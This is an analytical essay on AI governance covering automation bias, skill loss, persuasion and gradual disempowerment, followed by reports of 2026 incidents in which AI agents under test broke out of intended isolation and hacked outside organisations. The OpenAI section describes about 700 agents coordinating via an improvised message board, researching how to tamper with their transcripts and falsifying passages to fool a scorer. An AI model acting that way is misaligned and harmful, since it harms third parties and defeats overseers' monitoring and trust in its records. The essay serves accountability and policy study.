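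Paz's main example, which is invented, is a rule against discrimination by high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. Companies respond by replacing one system with several smaller ones, including a filter, a recommendation tool and a human review, each of which falls below the threshold for strict duties. Auditors find nothing wrong with the individual parts, but the combination still discriminates. Paz says this pattern occurs repeatedly but gives no data or named cases.

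The example also doesn't fit the AI Act very well. The Act exempts some tools that only do preparatory work, which gives companies a reason to split a system up. But a listed tool that profiles people always counts as high-risk, and a program that filters job applicants by evaluating their personal characteristics would usually be profiling them. The legislators evidently anticipated some of the problem. Companies may still find ways around the rule, but a gap in one law would not show that every risk-based law must fail.

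In the companion paper *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, Paz (2025) draws on research into why engineering students drop out. That research traces dropout to a combination of rigid course requirements, university rules and economic shocks, and suggests that well-meant measures often have unintended effects. Paz argues that the lessons carry over because both education and AI involve feedback, adaptation and unpredictable results. But banking and road traffic also have these features, and regulation has had considerable success in both. The shared features therefore don't show that the same remedies will work or fail in education and AI.

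Potts (2025) argues in *Governing Hyperobjects* that AI has become a "hyperobject", the philosopher Timothy Morton's word for something so spread out in time and space that nobody can see the whole of it, such as global warming. In Potts's view, an authority can regulate a system only if it stands outside the system and has a model of how it works, and neither is possible with AI. Potts therefore considers attempts to make AI visible to the state, write limits on it and enforce them "doomed to failure", and recommends governing AI from within, through rules built into the technology that people and machines develop together.

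The ozone layer is a good counterexample. The damage to it was worldwide, lasted for decades and was detectable only with instruments, and nobody could stand outside the atmosphere to manage it. Governments still agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals responsible, which they did by regulating particular products and factories, and the layer is recovering. Potts concedes that any particular AI system can be "targeted, contained and regulated", and gives a central bank controlling inflation as an example of regulation by feedback. A central bank is part of the economy it regulates, and its economic models are often wrong.

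Potts's argument for rules built into the technology is stronger. The five-second trading pause in 2010 came from such a rule, and no official could have acted as quickly. But regulators can require such safeguards, as they did with circuit breakers, so the argument doesn't count against state regulation.

The evidence supports the narrower criticism that a regulator who checks each system separately can miss harm that arises among them. The Flash Crash and the German petrol stations show that this can happen even when each system works properly on its own. The AI Act's high-risk duties mostly apply to individual systems, so they don't require anyone to test how forty banks' agents behave together. Nobody has shown that regulators can't add such tests. Paz recommends simulating policies in advance, monitoring results across the whole system and revising rules as evidence comes in. A risk-based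 regulator could do all three.

How much a regulator needs to understand depends largely on how quickly and visibly the harm appears. A crash appears within minutes in a price that everyone is watching, so a circuit breaker can stop it before anyone knows the cause. Margins at German petrol stations rose over about a year and would not have triggered any automatic halt. Researchers could detect the increase because, since 2013, German law has required stations to report every price change to the competition authority.

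## How relying on AI weakens what officials and citizens can check

Researchers could detect the rise in German petrol margins because they had price data from outside the pricing software and knew how to analyse them. People who let AI make a judgement for them can gradually lose both the independent data and the skill needed to check it.

Suppose a financial regulator has an AI system read customers' complaint letters and pick out signs of new kinds of fraud. The system does this well, so staff read fewer letters. Those who were good at spotting fraud in them retire, and their successors never learn how. Eventually nobody in the office can read the letters and tell whether the system is missing anything, so the office relies on the system's own error reports, which won't include types of fraud the system doesn't recognise.

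### Why better AI can leave weaker checkers

Each of these steps can be a reasonable decision. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organisation that uses both an automated checker and human experts to catch errors, and decides each period how much practice to pay for. Let *K* be the experts' skill, *G* the precision of the checker and *m* the probability of missing an error while the checker works. The main condition is:

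∂²*m*/∂*K*∂*G* > 0

More skill lowers *m*, but by less when the checker is more precise. Each hour of practice then prevents fewer errors, so an organisation that wants to keep its costs down pays for less practice.

In one model's numerical example, an organisation with the least precise checker catches 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. With the most precise checker, the organisation catches 99.3% while the checker works but only 21.5% when it fails, because it has stopped paying for routine practice. These percentages depend on invented costs and failure rates, so they don't predict what would happen in a real agency. The example does show that skill can be lost without complacency, because the managers in the model foresee the loss and accept it. The model assumes that experts and the checker can replace each other, whereas some tools make expert judgement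 more valuable.

Promising to retrain staff after a failure is not enough, because training takes time. If an organisation loses 10% of its skill each period and new training takes effect only in the fourth, it goes through three rounds of losses first. It must therefore start with about 1.37 times (1/0.9³) the skill it needs to have left by then.

Some regulators therefore require people to keep practicing their skills. In the United States, a licensed nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter, or else complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. An airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. The EU's AI Act requires companies that use high-risk AI to assign its oversight to competent, trained people, but Gan and Gan point out that it doesn't say how those people should stay competent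 once the AI does the routine work.

### Automation bias

People can also fail to use the skill they have. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system and discount evidence that it is wrong. A person may follow bad advice, or overlook a problem because the system raised no alarm.

Training in AI doesn't reliably stop people from following its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The scores cover all six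 cases, so the effect was presumably larger in the three flawed ones. About 70% of the participants chose to look at the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. No group worked without AI, so the trial doesn't show that the doctors would have done better alone.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a smaller effect among pathologists and other medical experts, who judged whether more than 25% of the cells in a tissue sample were tumour cells. AI advice led them to reverse their first judgement in 67 of 560 assessments. They corrected an error in 29 of these and abandoned a right answer in the other 38, which is about 7% of all assessments. That percentage understates how easily wrong advice misled them, because the AI was right in many of the 560 assessments.

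Skill seems to reduce the harm from wrong AI advice but doesn't eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. When later ones were wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced.

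Officials can also trust AI too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment in which 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, identified aircraft with advice from an AI or a human analyst. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for members of the public of similar age and education. Both groups more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice. Kahn and colleagues suggest that training helped the cadets judge better when to trust AI. But the cadets were also better at the task, with 77% correct in the practice rounds compared with 52% for the public, so they may have needed the advice less.

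Workload also affects how carefully officials check AI recommendations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants corrected fewer of an AI's errors when a correction took extra effort. A caseworker with a long queue is similarly tempted to let errors pass. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes random audits to find officials who approve recommendations faster than anyone could read them.

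Evidence from ordinary work is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which a chatbot prepared patients' cases before they saw a specialist. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish these specialists' notes from those of colleagues without the chatbot, which suggests that the specialists weren't copying its conclusions. However, the trial included no planted errors, so it can't show whether the specialists would have noticed them.

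### Loss of skill

The most discussed evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for growths that can become cancerous. A Polish study published in 2025 compared examinations done without AI before and after clinics introduced an AI detection tool. The share in which doctors found at least one such growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the published objections: the study covered only nineteen doctors, the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, and other measures, such as the number of growths found per examination, did not fall significantly.

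*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the trial was too small to rule out a moderate loss. The tool also had not improved the experienced doctors' results, so they may never have relied on it much.

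Experiments on learning are easier to interpret because researchers can randomly assign people to use AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews many of them, including a trial by Bastani and colleagues in high schools and one by Shen and Tamkin with software developers. The table adds *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), and *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026).

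| Experiment | Participants | Later performance without AI, compared with people who never had it |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, ordinary chatbot | About 1,000 school students in the whole trial | Exam scores 17% lower |
| Bastani and colleagues, chatbot that gave hints | Same trial | No detectable difference |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 developers learning new software | Quiz scores 17% lower |
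| Liu and colleagues, first experiment | 305 adults solving fractions | 57% solved, against 74% |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | 585 adults solving fractions | 71% solved, against 77% |
| *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* | Students | Test scores about a quarter of a standard deviation higher |
| *Designing Against Deskilling* | Learners who had to ask explicitly for full answers | No significant difference |

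Liu and colleagues' second fraction experiment is more reliable than their first. In the first, weak participants could stay in the AI group by copying the AI's answers, while similar people in the other group were excluded. The second screened everyone with a short test beforehand, and the gap between the groups shrank from 17 percentage points to six. Within the AI group, the 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the difference may partly reflect existing differences between them.

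Bastani and colleagues provide better evidence that design matters, because they assigned the two chatbots at random. The ordinary chatbot improved students' practice results by 48% and the one that gave hints improved them by 127%, but only the ordinary one lowered their exam scores. A manager who looked only at work done with AI would have missed the harm, and the workers might miss it too. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites experiments in which people reasoned better with ChatGPT but overestimated how well they had done.

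Fan concludes that none of this research supports a claim about whole populations, in either direction. Most of the experiments lasted minutes or weeks and tested people who were still learning. None tested regulators, whose work often consists of noticing unusual events. The mechanism is plausible for a government agency, and parts of it have good experimental support, but nobody has measured the whole sequence in an agency.

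### A benefits algorithm in Britain

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) used an automated tool to flag housing benefit claims that might be fraudulent or mistaken, and council staff then contacted the claimants to check their details. In a pilot, 64% of the flagged claims turned out to be wrong. In regular use, the figure was 37% in 2020-21, 34% in 2021-22 and 37% in 2022-23, according to The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024). Council staff reviewed more than 200,000 people whose claims were correct, and these checks cost about £4.4 million.

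The tool did not use AI or machine learning, so the case is not evidence about modern models in particular. It does not show automation bias either, since staff evidently found that most flagged claims were in order. The error rate is known only because they checked. The failure was above their level. The department launched the tool on the strength of the pilot, and the public learned that it performed about half as well as in the pilot only after the campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained the figures under freedom of information law. The department could still defend the programme on cost, as full reviews saved £2.71 for every pound spent in 2021-22. Finding a comparable error rate for the claims the tool did not flag would require checking a random sample of them.

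Outsiders still find such figures hard to get. In October 2026 an opposition MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation since 2023, how many referrals were upheld, and how the results differed between groups such as men and women. The department replied that it does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" and gave no outcome figures (UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026)). Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model that chooses claims for review, while staff made all the decisions. The two statements are compatible, because a review of a claim's accuracy is not a fraud investigation, but an MP who read only the first might not have known to ask about AI's role in reviews.

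Dependence on suppliers can make checking harder still. In June 2026 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee warned in *Rewiring the state* that the public sector relies on a few large technology companies, including Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, and is short of people with the right skills. A department has less reason to look for faults in a system if it can't replace the system or the staff who understand it.

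### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, an American airstrike hit a girls' school in Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths. US forces were using Maven, a Palantir system that combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers choose targets. Kahn and colleagues say Maven reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days.

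Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other press reports, citing US officials, blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played.

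The Pentagon began an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which cites a CNN report. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported in July that members of Congress were demanding the results. On 26 November, almost nine months after the strike, Newsweek wrote that the Pentagon had still not released them.

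In October David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed that a human had made the final decision. Even if he is right, AI's role is still unclear. An officer may have approved the target after checking recent photographs, or may have accepted the recommendation because there was no time to check. The officer and the software may also have used the same old record, in which case a careful human working without AI might have made the same mistake. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and the public can't tell which is true, most immediately because of military secrecy. Nobody outside the investigation can say whether the officers had also lost the ability to check.

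Removing AI would not by itself make such decisions safe. Kahn and colleagues recall that the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after the crew overruled the ship's combat system, which had correctly identified the plane as civilian.

### AI in rulemaking

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) states that agencies increasingly rely on AI to generate, interpret and carry out policy, but gives no figures. Reporters have documented a few cases in the United States. The Washington Post reported in July 2025 that the Department of Government Efficiency, which President Trump set up to cut spending, had built an AI tool to find federal regulations that the law did not require. The housing department had used it to make decisions on 1,083 sections of regulation in under two weeks. An employee there said the tool had misread some of the rules.

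In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Transportation Department planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. The department's general counsel told staff that it didn't need perfect rules, only "good enough" ones. Faster drafting could shorten regulatory lag, and officials still have to review a draft before it becomes law. But a lawyer who writes a rule about aircraft maintenance has to learn how maintenance works, and may discover that the rule would fail, while one who reviews a fluent draft can skip that work. The difference is the same as between asking a chatbot for a hint and asking it for the answer, although no experiment has tested its effect on people who write regulations.

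### Persuasion, news and floods of text

Citizens can correct a government only if they have a reasonably accurate view of what it is doing. AI can change people's political views in conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 language models. Training models to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive, and instructing them how to argue made them up to 27% more persuasive. The models persuaded mostly by making many factual claims, and a person can't check dozens of claims during a ten-minute chat. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

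AI chatbots probably influence voters less in real campaigns than in experiments. *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek, Lewis and colleagues, 2025) found that, before the 2024 US election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That is several times the measured effect of a typical political advertisement. But the researchers paid people to take part, whereas a campaign would first have to get voters to talk to its chatbot.

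People also use AI to follow the news. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey of news audiences in 48 markets, 7% of respondents, and 15% of those under 25, used chatbots for news each week. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed about 3,000 answers from four popular assistants. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, most often with sources. Companies have since replaced the models tested, so today's error rate may be quite different. Fewer errors wouldn't necessarily protect readers from being misled, though, if better answers led them to stop opening the original articles.

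Institutions that have to read what people send them face a different problem, because AI has made text easy to write but people still have to judge it. At arXiv, where many scientists post papers before publication, monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and moderators saw more thin papers of narrow scope. From 1 October, arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month, which its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called a stopgap. Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education.

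These figures don't show how many of the papers AI wrote, and submissions might have risen even faster without the limit. The limit means moderators don't have to guess who used AI, but it also blocks a productive scientist's third good paper. Adding reviewers may not be enough either. Gan and Gan report that the machine learning conference ICLR received 59.8% more submissions in 2025 than in 2024 and more than doubled its list of reviewers. But the number of senior reviewers, who weigh the reviews and help decide which papers to accept, grew by only 31.9%, so each handled about 14 papers instead of 12.

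Government agencies invite public comments on proposed rules and have to consider them. There is little good data on how many of these comments are written by AI, but the system was easy to flood even before ChatGPT. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 federal internet rule were fake. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used an early language model to submit 1,001 comments on a proposed change to health insurance in Idaho, more than half of the total the government received. People asked to tell them from human comments did no better than chance. Officials can ignore duplicates, but a thousand differently worded comments appear to come from a thousand people. If officials respond by having AI summarise the comments, they lose another source of information that didn't come through AI.

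### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over institutions as well as skill. People influence institutions openly by voting and choosing what to buy, but institutions also respond to people because they need them. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, a company needs workers and customers, and any of them can refuse to cooperate. If AI can do the work more cheaply, competition pushes companies and states to use it, and they then have less reason to care what people want, even if no AI seeks power.

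Kulveit and colleagues argue that each loss makes the others harder to reverse. Companies that earn more from AI can spend more on influencing laws, and a state that gets its revenue from those companies depends less on its citizens' consent. The researchers compare this with states that live on oil revenue, which need less from their people and often give them less say. AI that produces much of the news and entertainment may affect whether citizens notice or object. A government that doesn't need informed citizens also has less reason to inform them, which would weaken epistemic control.

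However, institutions respond to people for reasons other than need. Pensioners do little paid work but are politically powerful in most democracies because they vote. Norway has earned enormous sums from oil and remains democratic, probably because it had strong institutions before it found any. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live in societies that still need workers, and that nobody has yet seen what happens when a state needs hardly anyone. That is a fair reply, but it also means there is little direct historical evidence for their prediction.

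Another objection is that people could use AI to defend their interests. An AI that reliably served its users could read every bill in Congress, explain which ones would cost them money and draft their complaints. Whether this would work depends partly on whether the assistant serves the user or the company that sells it, and on whether large organisations have much better ones. The concern about weaker checks also depends on AI replacing most human work. If adoption is as slow as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, people will have time to notice the change and resist it. But the parts of a state that are hardest for people to watch, such as its intelligence services, could change long before the rest of the economy.

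### How AI can help people understand more

AI is persuasive because it can supply facts quickly, and the same ability can correct false beliefs. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 Americans talk with a chatbot that argued against a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker judged almost all of a sample of the chatbot's claims to be true. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to argue against the theory, so the result doesn't show how a chatbot would respond to someone who wanted to hear that the theory was right.

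AI has also helped groups find common ground. *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) describes a model trained to turn the written opinions of groups of people in Britain into statements each group could endorse, and to revise them after criticism. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. An agency could use such a tool to learn what thousands of commenters agree on, provided the commenters are real people.

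In *Fact-Checking Information from Large Language Models Can Decrease Headline Discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed people news headlines with a model's verdict on each. The model recognised 90% of the false headlines, but its verdicts did not make people better on average at telling true headlines from false ones, whereas fact-checks written by humans did. When the model wrongly called a true headline false, people believed that headline less.

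For officials, too, the benefit depends on how good the AI is and how they use it. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a study of food assistance in the United States, cites a randomised trial in which chatbots helped caseworkers answer factual questions when the chatbots were accurate. A warning can reduce the harm when the AI is wrong. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 72 doctors ChatGPT's advice on six cases, with errors planted in the advice on three. Half the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard tests, and a green, amber or red light for each case, based on ratings from three models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. The lights help only when the three models don't share ChatGPT's mistake, and finding out how often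 they do requires someone who knows the right diagnosis without asking a model.

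## What the AI agent incidents of 2026 showed about detection and response

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, each found that AI agents under test had acted against other people's computer systems. All three employ specialists and keep detailed records of what their agents do, so they had a better chance of noticing trouble than a bank or a benefits office would. Their performance therefore probably overstates how quickly most institutions can detect and correct a problem with AI agents.

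### Missed signals at OpenAI

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. According to its technical report, agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July while trying to pass the test.

Signs of trouble had appeared weeks earlier, in late May, when an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed that agents were reaching the internet when they should not have been. On 27 June the staff on call traced an alert from a monitoring tool to the test but advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an internal server had failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took the server offline, closed the weaknesses they knew about and told the software's maker. Cybersecurity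 tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders who handled the July failure did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Some employees had important information in May, but it did not reach the people who could have acted on it. Nearly eight weeks passed between the observation in May and the alert on 19 July that led OpenAI to uncover the attack. A law requiring OpenAI to share its knowledge with a regulator would not have helped much if the company's own security leaders lacked that knowledge.

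Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's records then helped identify the intruder. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July, told Hugging Face the same day and told the public on 21 July.

OpenAI concluded that safeguards it already used in its products would have identified the activity as unsafe. It had left them out of the test to measure the models' full abilities, so in this respect it monitored its customers' agents more closely than those in its own research environment. After the attack, OpenAI quarantined the model mainly responsible, delayed some training runs and put more computing power into monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, also linked the company's new safeguards to how fast it develops models.

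### What METR was allowed to investigate

OpenAI invited METR to examine the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report.

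METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had taken part in the attack. The public had previously thought only one or two agents were involved, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Some of the confusion may have come from mistaking models for agents, since OpenAI identified two models behind the attack but was running many copies of each. METR believes the agents achieved things together that none could have achieved alone, so the incident is a real example of group behaviour that tests of single agents can miss.

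The investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. OpenAI chose the period they examined, from 26 June to 13 July, and could remove any non-public information from their report except the general scope and terms of the work. METR said that, apart from removals noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR took no payment, though it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its experiments.

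METR's investigation did not cover the earlier incidents during training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, or OpenAI's investigation and planned remedies. METR therefore could not check OpenAI's explanation of why staff missed the signals in May or assess whether the new safeguards were adequate. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but OpenAI had engaged it as an adviser. The public learned a good deal from an independent source about what the agents did, but much less about why people failed to stop them.

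### Anthropic's search of its records

Anthropic discovered its own incidents by reviewing old records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July, after OpenAI's disclosure, that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. An outside partner had built the tests. Claude's instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

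Anthropic's search of about 141,000 transcripts for these cases missed a fourth incident, from January 2026. According to its 9 September assessment, Anthropic found that incident in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and Claude found no other case of similar or greater severity.

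The fourth incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months when preparations for an outside investigation helped uncover it. The size of the wider search is reassuring, but the search relied on Claude to judge Claude's behaviour. Anthropic also tested its new monitors against the incidents. The monitors that can block an action as it happens reliably caught this kind of behaviour, but another type, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would have missed the most serious incident.

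Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. By September its researchers had rerun parts of the transcripts with altered evidence and studied the models' internal activity. They concluded that the models had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way about whether the systems were real. Anthropic admitted that "we should have avoided making such strong claims" about what Claude believed. A regulator who relied only on the July report might have ordered companies to configure their test networks properly but missed the fault in the models.

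Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes closer monitoring and new requirements for outside testing partners. Anthropic also signed an agreement giving METR at least eight weeks to investigate, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. These terms are much broader than those OpenAI gave METR.

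Meta and Google later confirmed similar cases. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during a test, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

### How AISI lost sight of its own test

AISI should have been in a better position than most public bodies, because it specialises in testing dangerous abilities and had itself chosen the task, the models and the level of internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, including an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project. One of the project's maintainers rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence that any of the actions caused real harm.

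The agents began acting against outsiders on 25 July. On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. That was a much better response than OpenAI's in June, when staff investigated an alert and let the test continue. But detection took about three days, and the alert came from general security monitoring. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch this test as it ran.

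AISI had given the agents internet access, as it often did, so that they would have the same tools as a human attacker. It had considered the risk acceptable with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. Legislation lags in the same way, but AISI was an expert organisation that could have changed its rule without asking a parliament, a standards committee or a company.

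Lack of warning is only a partial excuse. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, four days before the activity at AISI began. OpenAI had meant to keep its agents off the internet, whereas AISI had given its agents access, but the disclosure was still a reason to watch any test of hacking ability more closely. Four days may have been too short to build new monitoring, but a cautious manager could have postponed the test.

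AISI stopped its highest-risk cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that the institute could resume most of its evaluation work. By then, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, AISI had tightened internet access controls, introduced monitoring during tests and reviewed its test design. In a follow-up on 23 October, AISI (2026) examined how failures in the model's behaviour had contributed.

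The pause was sensible, but for about two months it kept AISI from running the tests most likely to show the government what the newest models could do in an attack. A regulator needs tests that are realistic enough to be informative and safe enough to keep running. More expertise helps with both, though AISI already had more than most governments do.

### How quickly people found out

The table compares the incidents for which the operators published detailed accounts. The legal answers refer only to laws about AI.

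| Incident | When agents acted | Who noticed | Time until the operator knew | Public told | Did AI law require a report? | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Break-in from 11 to 13 July 2026 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI on 19 July | Nine days from the start of the break-in to the connection with OpenAI's agents | 21 July | Unclear | More monitoring, stricter isolation, delayed training |
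| Anthropic, first three incidents | Before 30 July 2026 | Anthropic, in a review of old transcripts | Only discovered in the later review | 30 July | Probably not | New rules for testing partners, live monitoring |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January 2026 | Anthropic, while gathering records for METR | About seven months | 9 September | Probably not | Much wider search of transcripts |
| AISI | 25 to 28 July 2026 | AISI's security team | About three days | 4 August | Probably not | Two-month pause, tighter internet controls, live monitoring |

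AISI is part of the British government, so at least one public body knew of its incident on 28 July. AISI told GitHub, where the agents had acted, before it published. It is harder to trace when the companies informed governments. In the introduction to its technical report, OpenAI gives the dates it told Hugging Face and the public. In the introduction to its September assessment, Anthropic says it notified everyone affected. Neither introduction mentions a report to a government, though the companies may have made one privately.

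The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warns against treating the cases as one problem, because they came from different failures and call for different remedies. Proper test isolation would probably have prevented Anthropic's incidents, as the company believes, but AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access. All the cases happened during tests rather than in ordinary commercial use, which matters a great deal for the law.

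### Whether the law required a report

The EU's AI Act mostly regulates models and products that companies put on the market or into use. As adopted in 2024, Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before that point, except for testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI says the model mainly responsible for the attack was a prototype it never intended to release, so the exclusion seems to apply. The exception for real-world testing doesn't seem to, even though agents reached Hugging Face, because the Act uses that phrase for trials that someone sets up to collect data outside a laboratory, and nobody planned this attack.

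If OpenAI was already selling the second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in the EU, a test of it did not clearly come before release. Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, but the Act defines these by their results, such as death, serious damage to property or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The attack was probably not serious enough to qualify. The AI Office also had not yet taken on its full enforcement role.

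California's law on frontier developers, SB 53, depends less on whether a model is for sale. As signed in September 2025, it gives developers 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Most of the incidents it lists involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophe, and nothing like that happened at Hugging Face. But the list also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

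This part of the law arguably applied. METR found that agents had researched how to tamper with their own transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsified passages. ExploitGym is a test of hacking, so OpenAI had not designed it to bring out deception. But the agents were mainly trying to fool an automated scorer, so OpenAI could argue that this was cheating on a test and did not show a greater risk of catastrophe.

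The deadline is debatable too. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 19 July, it had until 3 August to report it. If it discovered the incident on 5 July, when staff found that agents had taken over a server, the deadline was 20 July, the day before OpenAI went public. The incident therefore did fall into a grey zone, at least on the wording of these two laws. A court or an agency could settle the question in California, but the EU's exclusion for testing looks more deliberate, and changing it might require an amendment.

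The legal position of the others is somewhat clearer. Anthropic found no injuries and no attempt by Claude to conceal its actions, so California's duty probably did not apply. That duty falls on developers, not on government testers such as AISI. Ordinary laws against hacking still protect the victims, but they often require proof that a person intended the intrusion, and OpenAI says no human directed its agents.

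The US government did not close the gap that summer. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in early August the White House completed a framework for testing models' hacking abilities. President Trump had ordered the framework on 2 June, before the attack, and companies can decline to take part.

### Whether voluntary disclosure worked

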